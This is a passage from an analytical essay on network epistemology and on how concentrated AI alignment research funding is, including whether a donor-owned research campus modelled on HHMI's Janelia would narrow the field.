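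Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Because the study was large and careful, most researchers sensibly believed it and worked on stomach acid instead, without anyone having to suppress doubts. The theory that bacteria cause ulcers did not get a serious hearing again for about 25 years. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it was right.

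### When the effect disappears

Zollman said that the ordering of his networks held regardless of how much the two methods differed in quality. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many more settings and found that the effect usually vanished.

In Zollman's original runs, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With a gap that small, even 1,000 trials a round can easily make the worse method look better. Rosenstock and colleagues kept his ten researchers and 1,000 trials but raised the new method's success rate. At 51%, the circle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, there was no difference, because both networks practically always got the right answer.

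Larger groups also did well however they communicated. With 100 researchers and Zollman's tiny gap, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the circle 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average to get there, while the circle took 1,977, about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Isolation helped most when there were few researchers, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. The complete network was not more reliable than the circle in any setting tested, so reducing contact didn't make these groups less accurate, but it did slow them down, usually for no benefit.

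In the 2016 preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract omits this claim, and the article is more cautious, saying that the results should lower confidence in the effect "to some degree" because nobody knows which settings resemble real fields. This caution seems right. A field that misses an improvement of 0.1 percentage points loses very little, so the danger looks trivial in that case. But the effect is also larger when batches of data are small, and a laboratory may get only a handful of attempts at a difficult experiment.

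Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that there are better remedies than limiting what scientists learn from one another. A group can require more data before it gives up on a method, or include some people who keep exploring an option that looks worse. Either remedy on its own would preserve variety for a while and still let everyone see all the evidence, so a campus could adopt one without moving anybody further apart. Zollman had found in a 2010 version of the model that stubborn researchers could have the same effect as missing links between researchers, but that a group with both stubborn members and few links may never agree.

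### A method dropped too early

When one body decides for everyone, a few unlucky trials can make everyone lose a good method. Suppose that a new method works 60% of the time, and that a group tries it five times and drops it if fewer than half the trials succeed. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 0.010, 0.077 and 0.230, which add up to 0.32, so the group will drop the method almost a third of the time.

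If ten groups each run five trials and decide independently, the probability that all of them drop the method is 0.32 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 100,000. If one leadership pools the same 50 trials and applies the same rule for everyone, it drops the method whenever there are fewer than 25 successes, which happens about 6% of the time. The leadership is much less likely to be wrong than any single group because it has ten times the data, but when it is wrong, no group keeps testing the method, so the mistake goes undiscovered.

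Small independent groups are also more likely than the pooled leadership to keep a method they ought to drop. If the new method works only 40% of the time, each group has a 32% chance of getting at least three successes and keeping it, compared with about 10% for the pooled leadership.

The table adds two intermediate cases, in which some groups belong to a campus that pools its trials and the others decide for themselves. Each of the four arrangements has 50 trials in total.

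| Arrangement | Chance that everyone drops the good method | Groups expected to keep the good method | Groups expected to keep the bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent groups | 0.001% | 6.8 of 10 | 3.2 of 10 |
| Campus of five, five outside | 0.05% | 7.6 of 10 | 2.4 of 10 |
| Campus of nine, one outside | 2.7% | 8.9 of 10 | 1.1 of 10 |
| One leadership for all ten | 5.7% | 9.4 of 10 | 1.0 of 10 |

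On average, pooling leads more groups to use the good method and fewer to waste time on the bad one. Independence is better only in the first column, so the case for it depends on how bad it would be for the whole field to lose the good method. Pooling is clearly better if someone would rediscover the method within a year, but if the field would ignore it for 25 years, as with ulcers, a 6% risk of losing it may be too high.

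A campus with half the groups in its field barely raises that risk, but one with nine-tenths of them raises it to nearly 3%. The campus's share of its field affects the risk much more than how closely its members work together.

Leaders could reduce the risk by being more patient. If they dropped the method only when it had fewer than 20 successes in 50 trials, they would lose the good one about once in 700 cases but keep the bad one more than half the time. No rule based on 50 trials avoids both mistakes, so leaders have to decide which they would rather risk. Janelia's founders said they wanted risky projects, so they ought to have preferred the patient rule.

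The figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. The replication study by Danchev and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this when teams share members or methods. The example also lets each group decide only once. If the groups that kept the method ran five more trials and judged it by those alone, only about one group in ten would still have the bad method, but the chance that all ten had dropped the good one would rise to about 0.2%.

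### Experiments with people

Computer models assume that people learn in a particular way, so it's useful to test real people. Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games, each with 16 people who searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. Players earned points for what they found and could see the choices and earnings of their neighbours in one of eight networks. The map had many places that looked fairly good, which was meant to favour slow communication, but the better-connected groups still did better. According to *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), which studied similar problems, Mason and Watts found that "efficient networks [those that spread information quickly] perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks".

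Derex and Boyd (2016) got the opposite result. They asked groups of six to discover chemical compounds in a virtual laboratory, where the compounds came in three levels and reaching a higher one depended on earlier discoveries. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that worked apart and exchanged members twice. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, reports that the partly separated groups reached higher levels. The separate pairs explored different possibilities, and the exchanges let them combine what they had found. The fully connected groups tended to follow the first success, which left them with less to combine.

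Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, also found an advantage for less contact, with participants and problems much closer to real research. They ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models, and groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. However, participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, while real researchers sometimes pursue a worse result because they think it could lead to something better.

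Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities, a standard problem in which a good route is easy to find but the best one is hard. Some people always saw their partners' routes, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. Constant contact produced better routes on average than working alone, but people found the best route less often. With intermittent contact, the average was nearly as good as with constant contact, and people found the best route nearly as often as those who worked alone. They improved most when they saw each other's routes after a period apart.

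This is encouraging for campuses, because a timetable is easier to change than a location. Janelia, for example, could have several groups work on the same question for six months without discussing it, then compare results. However, the experiment took minutes rather than years, and no participant had to defend a route they had spent a decade on.

### What decides which groups do better

Part of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters measured success. Mason and Watts measured how well people did on average across the group, which rewards the rapid spread of a good answer. Derex and Boyd measured how far the group got. In a research field, the best result usually matters more than the average one, since everybody can use the best one once it's known. A charity that pays for every group on a campus might reasonably care about the average as well.

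Sharing results quickly is less risky when a better answer is easy to recognise. In the oil game, a player could see at once that a neighbour had found more, so spreading the news quickly did little harm. Zollman's researchers had to infer which treatment was better from noisy results, and one unlucky round could mislead them all. Much of neuroscience is more like the treatment problem. It's easy to tell whether a microscope produces a sharper image, but hard to tell whether a theory of how the brain stores memories is broadly right. Close contact should therefore be safer for Janelia's tool-building than for its theories.

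Some separation also helps groups solve problems that require combining several discoveries. If everyone copies the first success, the group never makes the other discoveries it needs. This matters much less for a problem with a single good answer.

Whether slow or fast networks do better can depend on how people learn from each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), by Barkoczi and Galesic, compared ten networks in a simulation. Slow networks did better when people copied whoever was doing best, while fast networks did better when people copied the most common answer among their contacts. *Copy or collaborate?* finds that it also matters whether people copy finished answers or work on new ones together. People on a campus often collaborate, so experiments that allow only copying may make closeness look worse than it is.

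People may also experiment less when they can wait for a neighbour to do it. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) models this free-riding. In its model, better-connected groups produce less new knowledge and become more alike, though they make better use of the knowledge they have. A campus might overcome this problem by paying people to take risks rather than wait for others.

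In several models, an intermediate amount of contact works best. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), the average payoff was highest with an intermediate number of links, but the most advanced level the group reached kept rising as links were added. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, cites modelling in which too many links reduced variety and too few prevented people from combining ideas. A donor can't use these results to work out how many visitors or shared lunches would be too many, because a link in a model doesn't correspond to anything countable on a campus.

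### Closeness within a campus and isolation from the field

A remote site and a close community are separate factors in these models and can have opposite effects, though Janelia has both.

Close contact inside a campus makes its groups behave more like one large group. They have more data and make fewer mistakes, but they share the mistakes they make. Isolation from other institutions keeps those mistakes from spreading. If Janelia wrongly gave up on a method and nobody elsewhere heard about it, other laboratories would continue to use it. Likewise, a mistaken consensus at universities would take longer to reach Janelia. Its founders hoped for roughly this when they chose geographical separation, and Zollman's results give them some support. Isolation can therefore help a field keep its variety even if it harms the people on the campus, who miss results that would have corrected them.

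Complete isolation is much worse than having few links. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran a similar model 10,000 times on each of several networks. Random networks often split into disconnected groups. A group that had given up on the better option could then never find out that it was wrong, so the community couldn't reach a correct consensus. A network based on records of real people's changing contacts did reach one, but more slowly. *The origins of human cumulative culture* makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers. Full connection makes groups alike, while extreme fragmentation cuts them off from each other's inventions and makes them more likely to lose what they already know.

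The ulcer case shows why the links matter, because an independent holdout can save a field from a shared mistake only if other people eventually listen. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, was such a holdout. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get his results published, the Greek authorities fined him, and most researchers carried on studying acid for another two decades.

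So a campus that wanted the benefits of both arrangements would keep some of its groups working independently and stay in regular contact with outsiders who disagree with it. Janelia's conferences and visiting scientists provide that contact. Derex and Boyd's groups exchanged members rather than just results, which suggests that a visitor who stays for several months and then goes home may be more useful than one who gives a talk.

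The network models do not include a leader who can end a line of work. Each simulated researcher decides what to work on, so a sceptic with few links can continue as long as the evidence seems to justify it. At a donor-owned campus, the leadership can end a line of work even if the researchers see no reason to stop. In 2026, HHMI's leaders decided for both of Janelia's research areas at once, like the single leadership in the worked example, and the laboratories' independence from each other made no difference. Neuroscience still had hundreds of groups outside Janelia that could decide differently.

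## How concentrated AI alignment research already is

How well alignment research could withstand a decision like HHMI's depends on how many independent funders, employers and lines of thought the field has. These numbers can vary separately, so the field could have many funders but few lines of thought, or the reverse.

Most available figures cover "AI safety", which includes AI policy, security and training programmes as well as alignment research. Alignment research alone could be more or less concentrated.

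### One funder's share of philanthropic money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Published estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding run from about a third to 60%, mainly because the estimates include different things.

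*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives the lowest estimate of Coefficient Giving's share, at 30–40% of tracked funding from all sources since 2017. It puts Coefficient Giving's contribution at $336 million, which implies a total of $840 million to $1.1 billion. But the essay uses the $336 million figure inconsistently, later giving it as Coefficient Giving's donations to all causes since 2011. That seems too low, since Coefficient Giving reportedly gave away about $1 billion in 2025 alone.

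Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided about 60% of the $110–130 million the field received in 2024. But it also puts Coefficient Giving's spending at $50–63 million, which would be 38–57%. Both dollar estimates look too low. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, which is more than Leclerc's worldwide total.

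Coefficient Giving's own estimate of the total is much larger. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22–37%. Its share is probably higher, since the $168 million seems to leave out its grants for AI policy.

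Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, but he didn't show how he calculated this. A better source is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of what eleven funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of its entries are guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because one fund gives through another.

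| Basis | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, since 2017, all sources | $336m | $840m–1.1bn (implied) | 30–40% |
| Leclerc, 2024 | $50–63m | $110–130m | 38–57% (he says about 60%) |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168m | $450–750m (implied) | 22–37% |
| *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2025 | $400m | $554m | 72% |
| *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2026 (expected) | $1bn | $1.78bn | 56% |

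Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, which would make its share 70%. The list also leaves out small donors, so the true share of philanthropic money that year was probably about two-thirds. Correcting the smaller entries makes little difference. For example, the list counts all $34 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of it went to AI.

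Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding the squares. The total ranges from near 0, when there are many small participants, to 10,000, when there is only one. On the bulletin's figures, AI safety philanthropy scored about 5,400 in 2025 and should score about 3,800 in 2026. The American competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A new campus would raise or lower the score depending on who paid for it.

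The index is falling even though Coefficient Giving is spending far more, because the other funders on the list expect to increase their combined spending from $154 million to $780 million. Most of that increase comes from Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview advises wealthy donors, and its 2026 figure is its total for the first six months, doubled. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

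Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more donors. In its 2025 appeal, it said that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the funding and that others could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some in the meantime. It also claimed that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next ones, partly because Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities. Coefficient Giving advises donors, so it has some reason to make these grants sound attractive.

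Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped supporting, and said that it judged most research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, to be below its bar. He guessed that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money. Groups that Good Ventures does fund often get 80% of their income from it.

That income can be very uneven. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may just reflect an ordinary gap between large grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

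### Who chooses the projects

Coefficient Giving is also setting more of the agenda itself. Its staff increasingly identify a gap, recruit someone to fill it and help that person start an organisation, according to Muehlhauser (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They closed one of their open calls for proposals to make time for this. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, they do this because funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of applicants, but it moves Coefficient Giving away from funding "people, not projects", as HHMI does at universities, and towards the way HHMI runs Janelia.

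Very few people make these decisions. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million in grants that year. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator, so approval can be very fast. Twelve days after the first conversation about a new institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for it. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than the $154 million that all the other funders in the bulletin gave in 2025.

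### Governments, companies and their shareholders

Government money reduces Coefficient Giving's share, but not by much. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £50 million a year, and another British research agency has put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Canada has promised C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Together these programmes probably come to less than $100 million a year. Adding $100 million to the bulletin's total for 2025 would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 61%. Comparing governments' multi-year budgets with a single year of grants makes their role look much bigger than it is. Governments also mostly fund model testing and security, so they may diversify alignment research less than one would expect from their budgets.

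Spending by AI companies could make a much bigger difference, but they don't publish it. They would need to spend about $550 million a year on safety research to bring Coefficient Giving's share of the total down to a third. That is possible, given what they pay for staff and computing. The disagreement between "a third" and "more than half" may therefore be about whether to count company research.

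Researchers at OpenAI need the company's approval even though they don't need Coefficient Giving's, so it isn't obvious that they should be counted as independent. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on.

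The largest change may come from shareholders in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety in one year, it would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on the field in 2026.

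Much of this money may go elsewhere or arrive slowly. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it. The donors will also need advice, and only a few dozen people in the world evaluate AI safety grants seriously. Many of them work at Coefficient Giving, which already advises dozens of other funders, so it could keep its strong influence over grant decisions even as its share of the money falls.

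New donors could also replace one kind of dependence with another. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's founders own stakes in Anthropic, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round. A field with ten donors of this kind would look less concentrated on the index, but most of its income would depend on the success of companies that its researchers are supposed to criticise.

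### Two cities and a few fellowships

The best-known alignment groups are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Redwood, METR (which tests advanced models) and FAR.AI are in Berkeley, and OpenAI and Anthropic are 13 miles away in San Francisco. London has Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the British government's institute. Newer groups elsewhere include Yoshua Bengio's LawZero in Montreal, a centre in Paris and a government-backed institute in Beijing. Leclerc counts about ten core organisations, mostly in the Bay Area and London. Counting organisations is a poor guide to where people work, since one company's safety team may be bigger than several non-profits.

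The field looks much less concentrated if one counts everyone who publishes on the subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people who had published on safety but not ethics at twelve AI conferences since 2020, but 87% had only one paper. Because they stay in the field, a few hundred people in two cities could therefore have a large influence on which problems researchers work on, even if they write a small part of the published research.

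Unlike Janelia, this community has no shortage of newcomers. Many enter through fellowships of a few months rather than doctorates of five or six years. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in existing safety groups. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Others start with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 4,500 people. Coefficient Giving helps fund both programs, as well as many of the groups that hire their graduates.

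MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This is a good result, but it is self-reported and has no comparison group. People who compete for a place usually want to work in the field already, and many would have entered it without MATS.

Fellowships teach practical skills quickly and introduce people to employers, but they replace other functions of a doctorate less well. A fellow with a few months and a famous mentor has little reason to start an unfashionable project, and lacks a department where many people disagree with the mentor. Doctoral students aren't very independent either, as Larivière's data from Quebec showed, but they have several years to change their minds. Some leaders in the field also complain that fellowships work mostly as internships for the AI companies.

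Experienced people are much scarcer. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Muehlhauser writes that the organization regularly hires fewer grantmakers than planned. Universities could supply more mentors. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academia was "not hurting for students" in AI safety. But the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so people who can supervise others have strong reasons to leave.

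### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship is the most ambitious attempt to measure divisions between researchers. They examined the split between AI safety, which they associate with controlling powerful systems, and AI ethics, which deals with bias, fairness and accountability. They searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

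Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people on the same side. Chains of co-authors also connected the two sides less often than they would by chance. A chain of at most five steps linked a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

The 83.1% is probably too high because the study labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together, so they are likely to get the same label even if their interests are quite different. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between the labels and the shared papers. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together. The result also depends heavily on how the study treated people who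 worked on both subjects, since they made up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist without any division between safety and ethics. Removing these authors reduces their share of the paths to zero because they are no longer in the network, and the same zero appears in the randomised networks. Leclerc misreads the zero as evidence that removing them disconnects the two communities completely.

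Even a perfect version of this study would be weak evidence about whether alignment researchers agree with one another. Chemists and historians rarely write papers together, but this doesn't make chemistry a monoculture. The study also left out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where the Bay Area and London groups publish much of their alignment research. The study is good evidence that few people work on both safety and ethics, and that alignment researchers are therefore missing one possible source of criticism.

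### Which research directions have grown

Changes in what people work on are more informative about monoculture. Philosophy and strategy made up 67% of the field's recorded milestones (new organisations, major papers, grants and so on) between 2005 and 2013, but 6% between 2024 and mid-2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. The early figure rests on only nine events, and recent years have much fuller records, but the direction of change is clear enough. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which did much of the early philosophy, closed in 2024. In the same year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations research began, moved from research to policy and communications.

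Other directions succeeded and became part of ordinary AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research. Every major AI company now uses it, and few people still think of it as a separate safety topic.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a neural network, has been the fashionable direction in recent years. Preprints that mention it or closely related methods rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Preprints on AI safety as a whole grew slightly faster, from 351 to 3,813. These keyword counts miss work that uses other terms and include some irrelevant work, but they are probably good enough to show that interpretability hasn't crowded out the rest of the field.

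The number of organisations is growing too. At least 24 new ones started in 2024, many of them with fewer than six people and a single speciality, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. So the field has more groups and more technical approaches than it had five years ago, but fewer people doing the theoretical work it began with. In Kitcher's model, this shift is sensible if the theoretical approach has little chance of success, but if it has a fair chance, too many people may have left it.

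### The charge of insularity

Celia Ford makes the fullest case that the field is too closed, in an article for Transformer, an online publication about AI. She describes researchers who live together, date each other, get money from the same few donors and publish on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. She argues that when such people work in a handful of buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate.

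Some of Ford's evidence is about research quality. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the existing literature and "reinvent" known methods. She also cites a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper warns that most claims of scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected it, and compares them to the scientists who overinterpreted apes' use of sign language in the 1970s. Danchev and colleagues found that results were less likely to hold up in this situation, although their data were about genes and drugs.

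She also quotes the reasons people gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, for not publishing at academic conferences. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." If that is typical, it is a damaging admission, because researchers publish partly to hear from people they wouldn't have thought of talking to.

Anton Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, makes a related complaint about AI safety policy groups. He argues that a few funders with similar ideas of a good organisation decided which groups to start, and that recruits came from a few universities and programmes. The groups now tend to support the same proposals, so when one makes a political mistake, they all suffer. Leicht thinks this approach was very successful at first, when almost nobody else took the subject seriously. His argument is about political strategy and doesn't show that technical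 researchers think alike.

Researchers defend informal publication mainly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Researchers can also point out that peer review in machine learning has serious problems, including reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviewing, and that nearly everyone in the field now posts papers before review. Discussion on LessWrong can be faster and more detailed than a conference review.

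This is a good reason to post results early, but a weaker reason not to submit them anywhere afterwards, since a group can do both. Quick comments from people who share the group's assumptions are also least useful for catching the mistakes that Ford is worried about. A group could instead pay a few sceptical outsiders to check its most influential results, which would take less time.

The other reply is that people in the field disagree sharply. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing AI takeovers than those who expected it later. The respondents also disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether AI systems could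 do the research themselves.

The range of estimates, from 5% to 95%, suggests the group doesn't suffer from groupthink. But everyone who attends such a summit already thinks the subject is important, so the survey leaves out people who consider the risk negligible. Respondents also largely agreed about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Several widely read memos for the event had promoted that topic, and they may simply have been persuasive.

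### Shared funders and shared beliefs

Concentrated funding and shared beliefs each sometimes occur without the other, though critics often treat the funding figures as evidence that alignment researchers think alike. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published Ford's criticism of Coefficient Giving's network. The funder also supports research with quite different aims. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, while another grantee has worked on mathematical proofs that AI-written code is correct.

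METR, by contrast, chose not to depend on Coefficient Giving. But its founder and several researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. If its staff think like others in the field, their funding can't be the main reason. Shared friends, employers and reading would be better explanations.

It is harder to tell why interpretability is popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Grants specifically for interpretability total only about $1 million in public records, so philanthropists don't seem to have made it popular through direct funding. But this total excludes general grants to groups that work on it, and Anthropic's own spending, which may well be much larger. Anthropic could also have made the subject attractive by publishing striking results.

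Leclerc argues that separate funders created the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Ten foundations have promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, and none of their five priorities mentions alignment. But the division could easily have come first, with donors choosing the community that already shared their concerns.

A dominant funder can narrow a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose researchers hold ten views and the funder finds seven promising. Groups pursuing those seven hire staff and train fellows, while the other groups shrink or close. Ten years later, most people in the field will hold one of the seven views, even though everyone has been honest about what they believe. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of a safety start-up who asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was turned down. He described the field as having "effectively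 one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

One disappointed applicant proves little, since a funder with good judgement also turns people down. The rejected applications would be the best evidence. If Coefficient Giving published them, perhaps without names, outsiders could check whether it had turned down mostly weak proposals or mostly particular ideas, and how many of the rejected groups found money elsewhere.

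## Whether one donor-owned campus would narrow alignment research

No donor appears to have proposed an alignment campus that it would own and staff itself, as HHMI does at Janelia, so the case is hypothetical. The closest proposals leave ownership open or give it to a government. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, an entry in a donor's competition for project ideas, proposed one institute where hundreds to thousands of researchers would have as much computing as the leading AI companies, good housing and healthcare, and a location safe from global catastrophes. It leaves open who would choose their research. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes a British proposal for a public laboratory called Sentinel, loosely modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

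The nearest real case is Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving this year. According to its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant its biggest yet for technical safety in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the money depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

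Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so it could shut down most of the organisation by not renewing the grant, even though it doesn't own Resolution or employ its researchers. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later.

### Fifteen per cent of one donor's budget

Janelia took just under 15% of HHMI's operating budget in 2019, and university investigators were still HHMI's largest expense. Rubin and O'Shea present building a campus, instead of adding 60 investigators, as a way to diversify. HHMI already funded hundreds of university laboratories and would still have had them if Janelia had failed. A campus could take on work that those laboratories generally didn't, such as large collaborations and tools tested thoroughly enough for others to rely on.

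A campus that took 15% of an alignment donor's budget could be a much larger part of its field. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, so 15% would be $150 million, or 8% of all the philanthropic money that the largest funders expect to give that year. In 2025, when there was less money, Janelia's $130 million budget would have equalled 23% of the total. These percentages are for AI safety as a whole, and the share of alignment research alone would be higher. (Counting the AI companies' own research would lower it again.)

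A campus's share of the field's researchers probably matters more than its share of the funding, because funding is growing quickly and experienced researchers are scarce. Janelia's 350 scientists are a tiny fraction of the world's neuroscientists. A campus of 350 alignment researchers would be about as large as the few hundred people in the Bay Area and London who do most to set the field's direction. Resolution will be much smaller than that, but still far larger than most new alignment organisations.

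### Ownership, displacement and freedom of choice

The concentration index can show how much a campus would narrow a field if it uses the share of money controlled by each agenda-setter instead of each funder. If fifty independent groups each have 2 of the field's 100 units of money, the index is 50 × 2², or 200. If fifteen of those groups then lose their 30 units to a campus whose leadership sets a single agenda, and close, the index rises to 35 × 2² + 30², or 1,040.

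If the 30 units are new money, all fifty groups survive. Each has 1.54% of the 130 total units, the campus has 23.1%, and the index is 651. If the campus also lets its fifteen groups choose their own questions, 65 groups set their own agendas, each with 1.54% of the total. The index then falls to 154, which is lower than before the campus existed.

The table adds an index for funders, assuming one originally provides 60 of the 100 units and four others provide 10 each. AI safety philanthropy is now roughly this uneven.

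| Who pays, and who chooses the research | Index of agenda-setters | Index of funders |
|---|---|---|
| No campus | 200 | 4,000 |
| Largest funder moves 30 units from existing groups; one agenda | 1,040 | 4,000 |
| Largest funder adds 30 units; one agenda | 651 | 5,030 |
| New donor adds 30 units; one agenda | 651 | 2,900 |
| New donor adds 30 units; five directors choose separately | 225 | 2,900 |
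| New donor adds 30 units; fifteen groups choose separately | 154 | 2,900 |

A new donor lowers concentration among funders however the campus is run. But if that donor's leadership picks one agenda, concentration among agenda-setters more than triples, because a single decision then directs almost a quarter of the field's money. The prospect of more donors is therefore only partly reassuring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market debuts of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation already has a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion. Spending a thousandth of that stake each year could pay for a campus the size of Janelia.

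New money can also draw researchers away from existing groups. If a campus has 30 new units to spend but hires half its researchers from those groups, an index that counts researchers instead of dollars comes to about 800. If it hires all of them from existing groups, the index is 1,040, the same as if no new money had arrived. Because experienced people are so scarce, a donor who brings only money could end up much closer to the second result than a count of dollars would suggest.

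Ownership determines how long any freedom lasts. The owner of a campus with fifteen independent groups could decide at any time that they should all work on the same problem, which would raise the index from 154 to 651 without moving any money. HHMI did something like this in June 2026. A grant funder can also lose interest, but a group with its own staff, board and lease can look for another funder.

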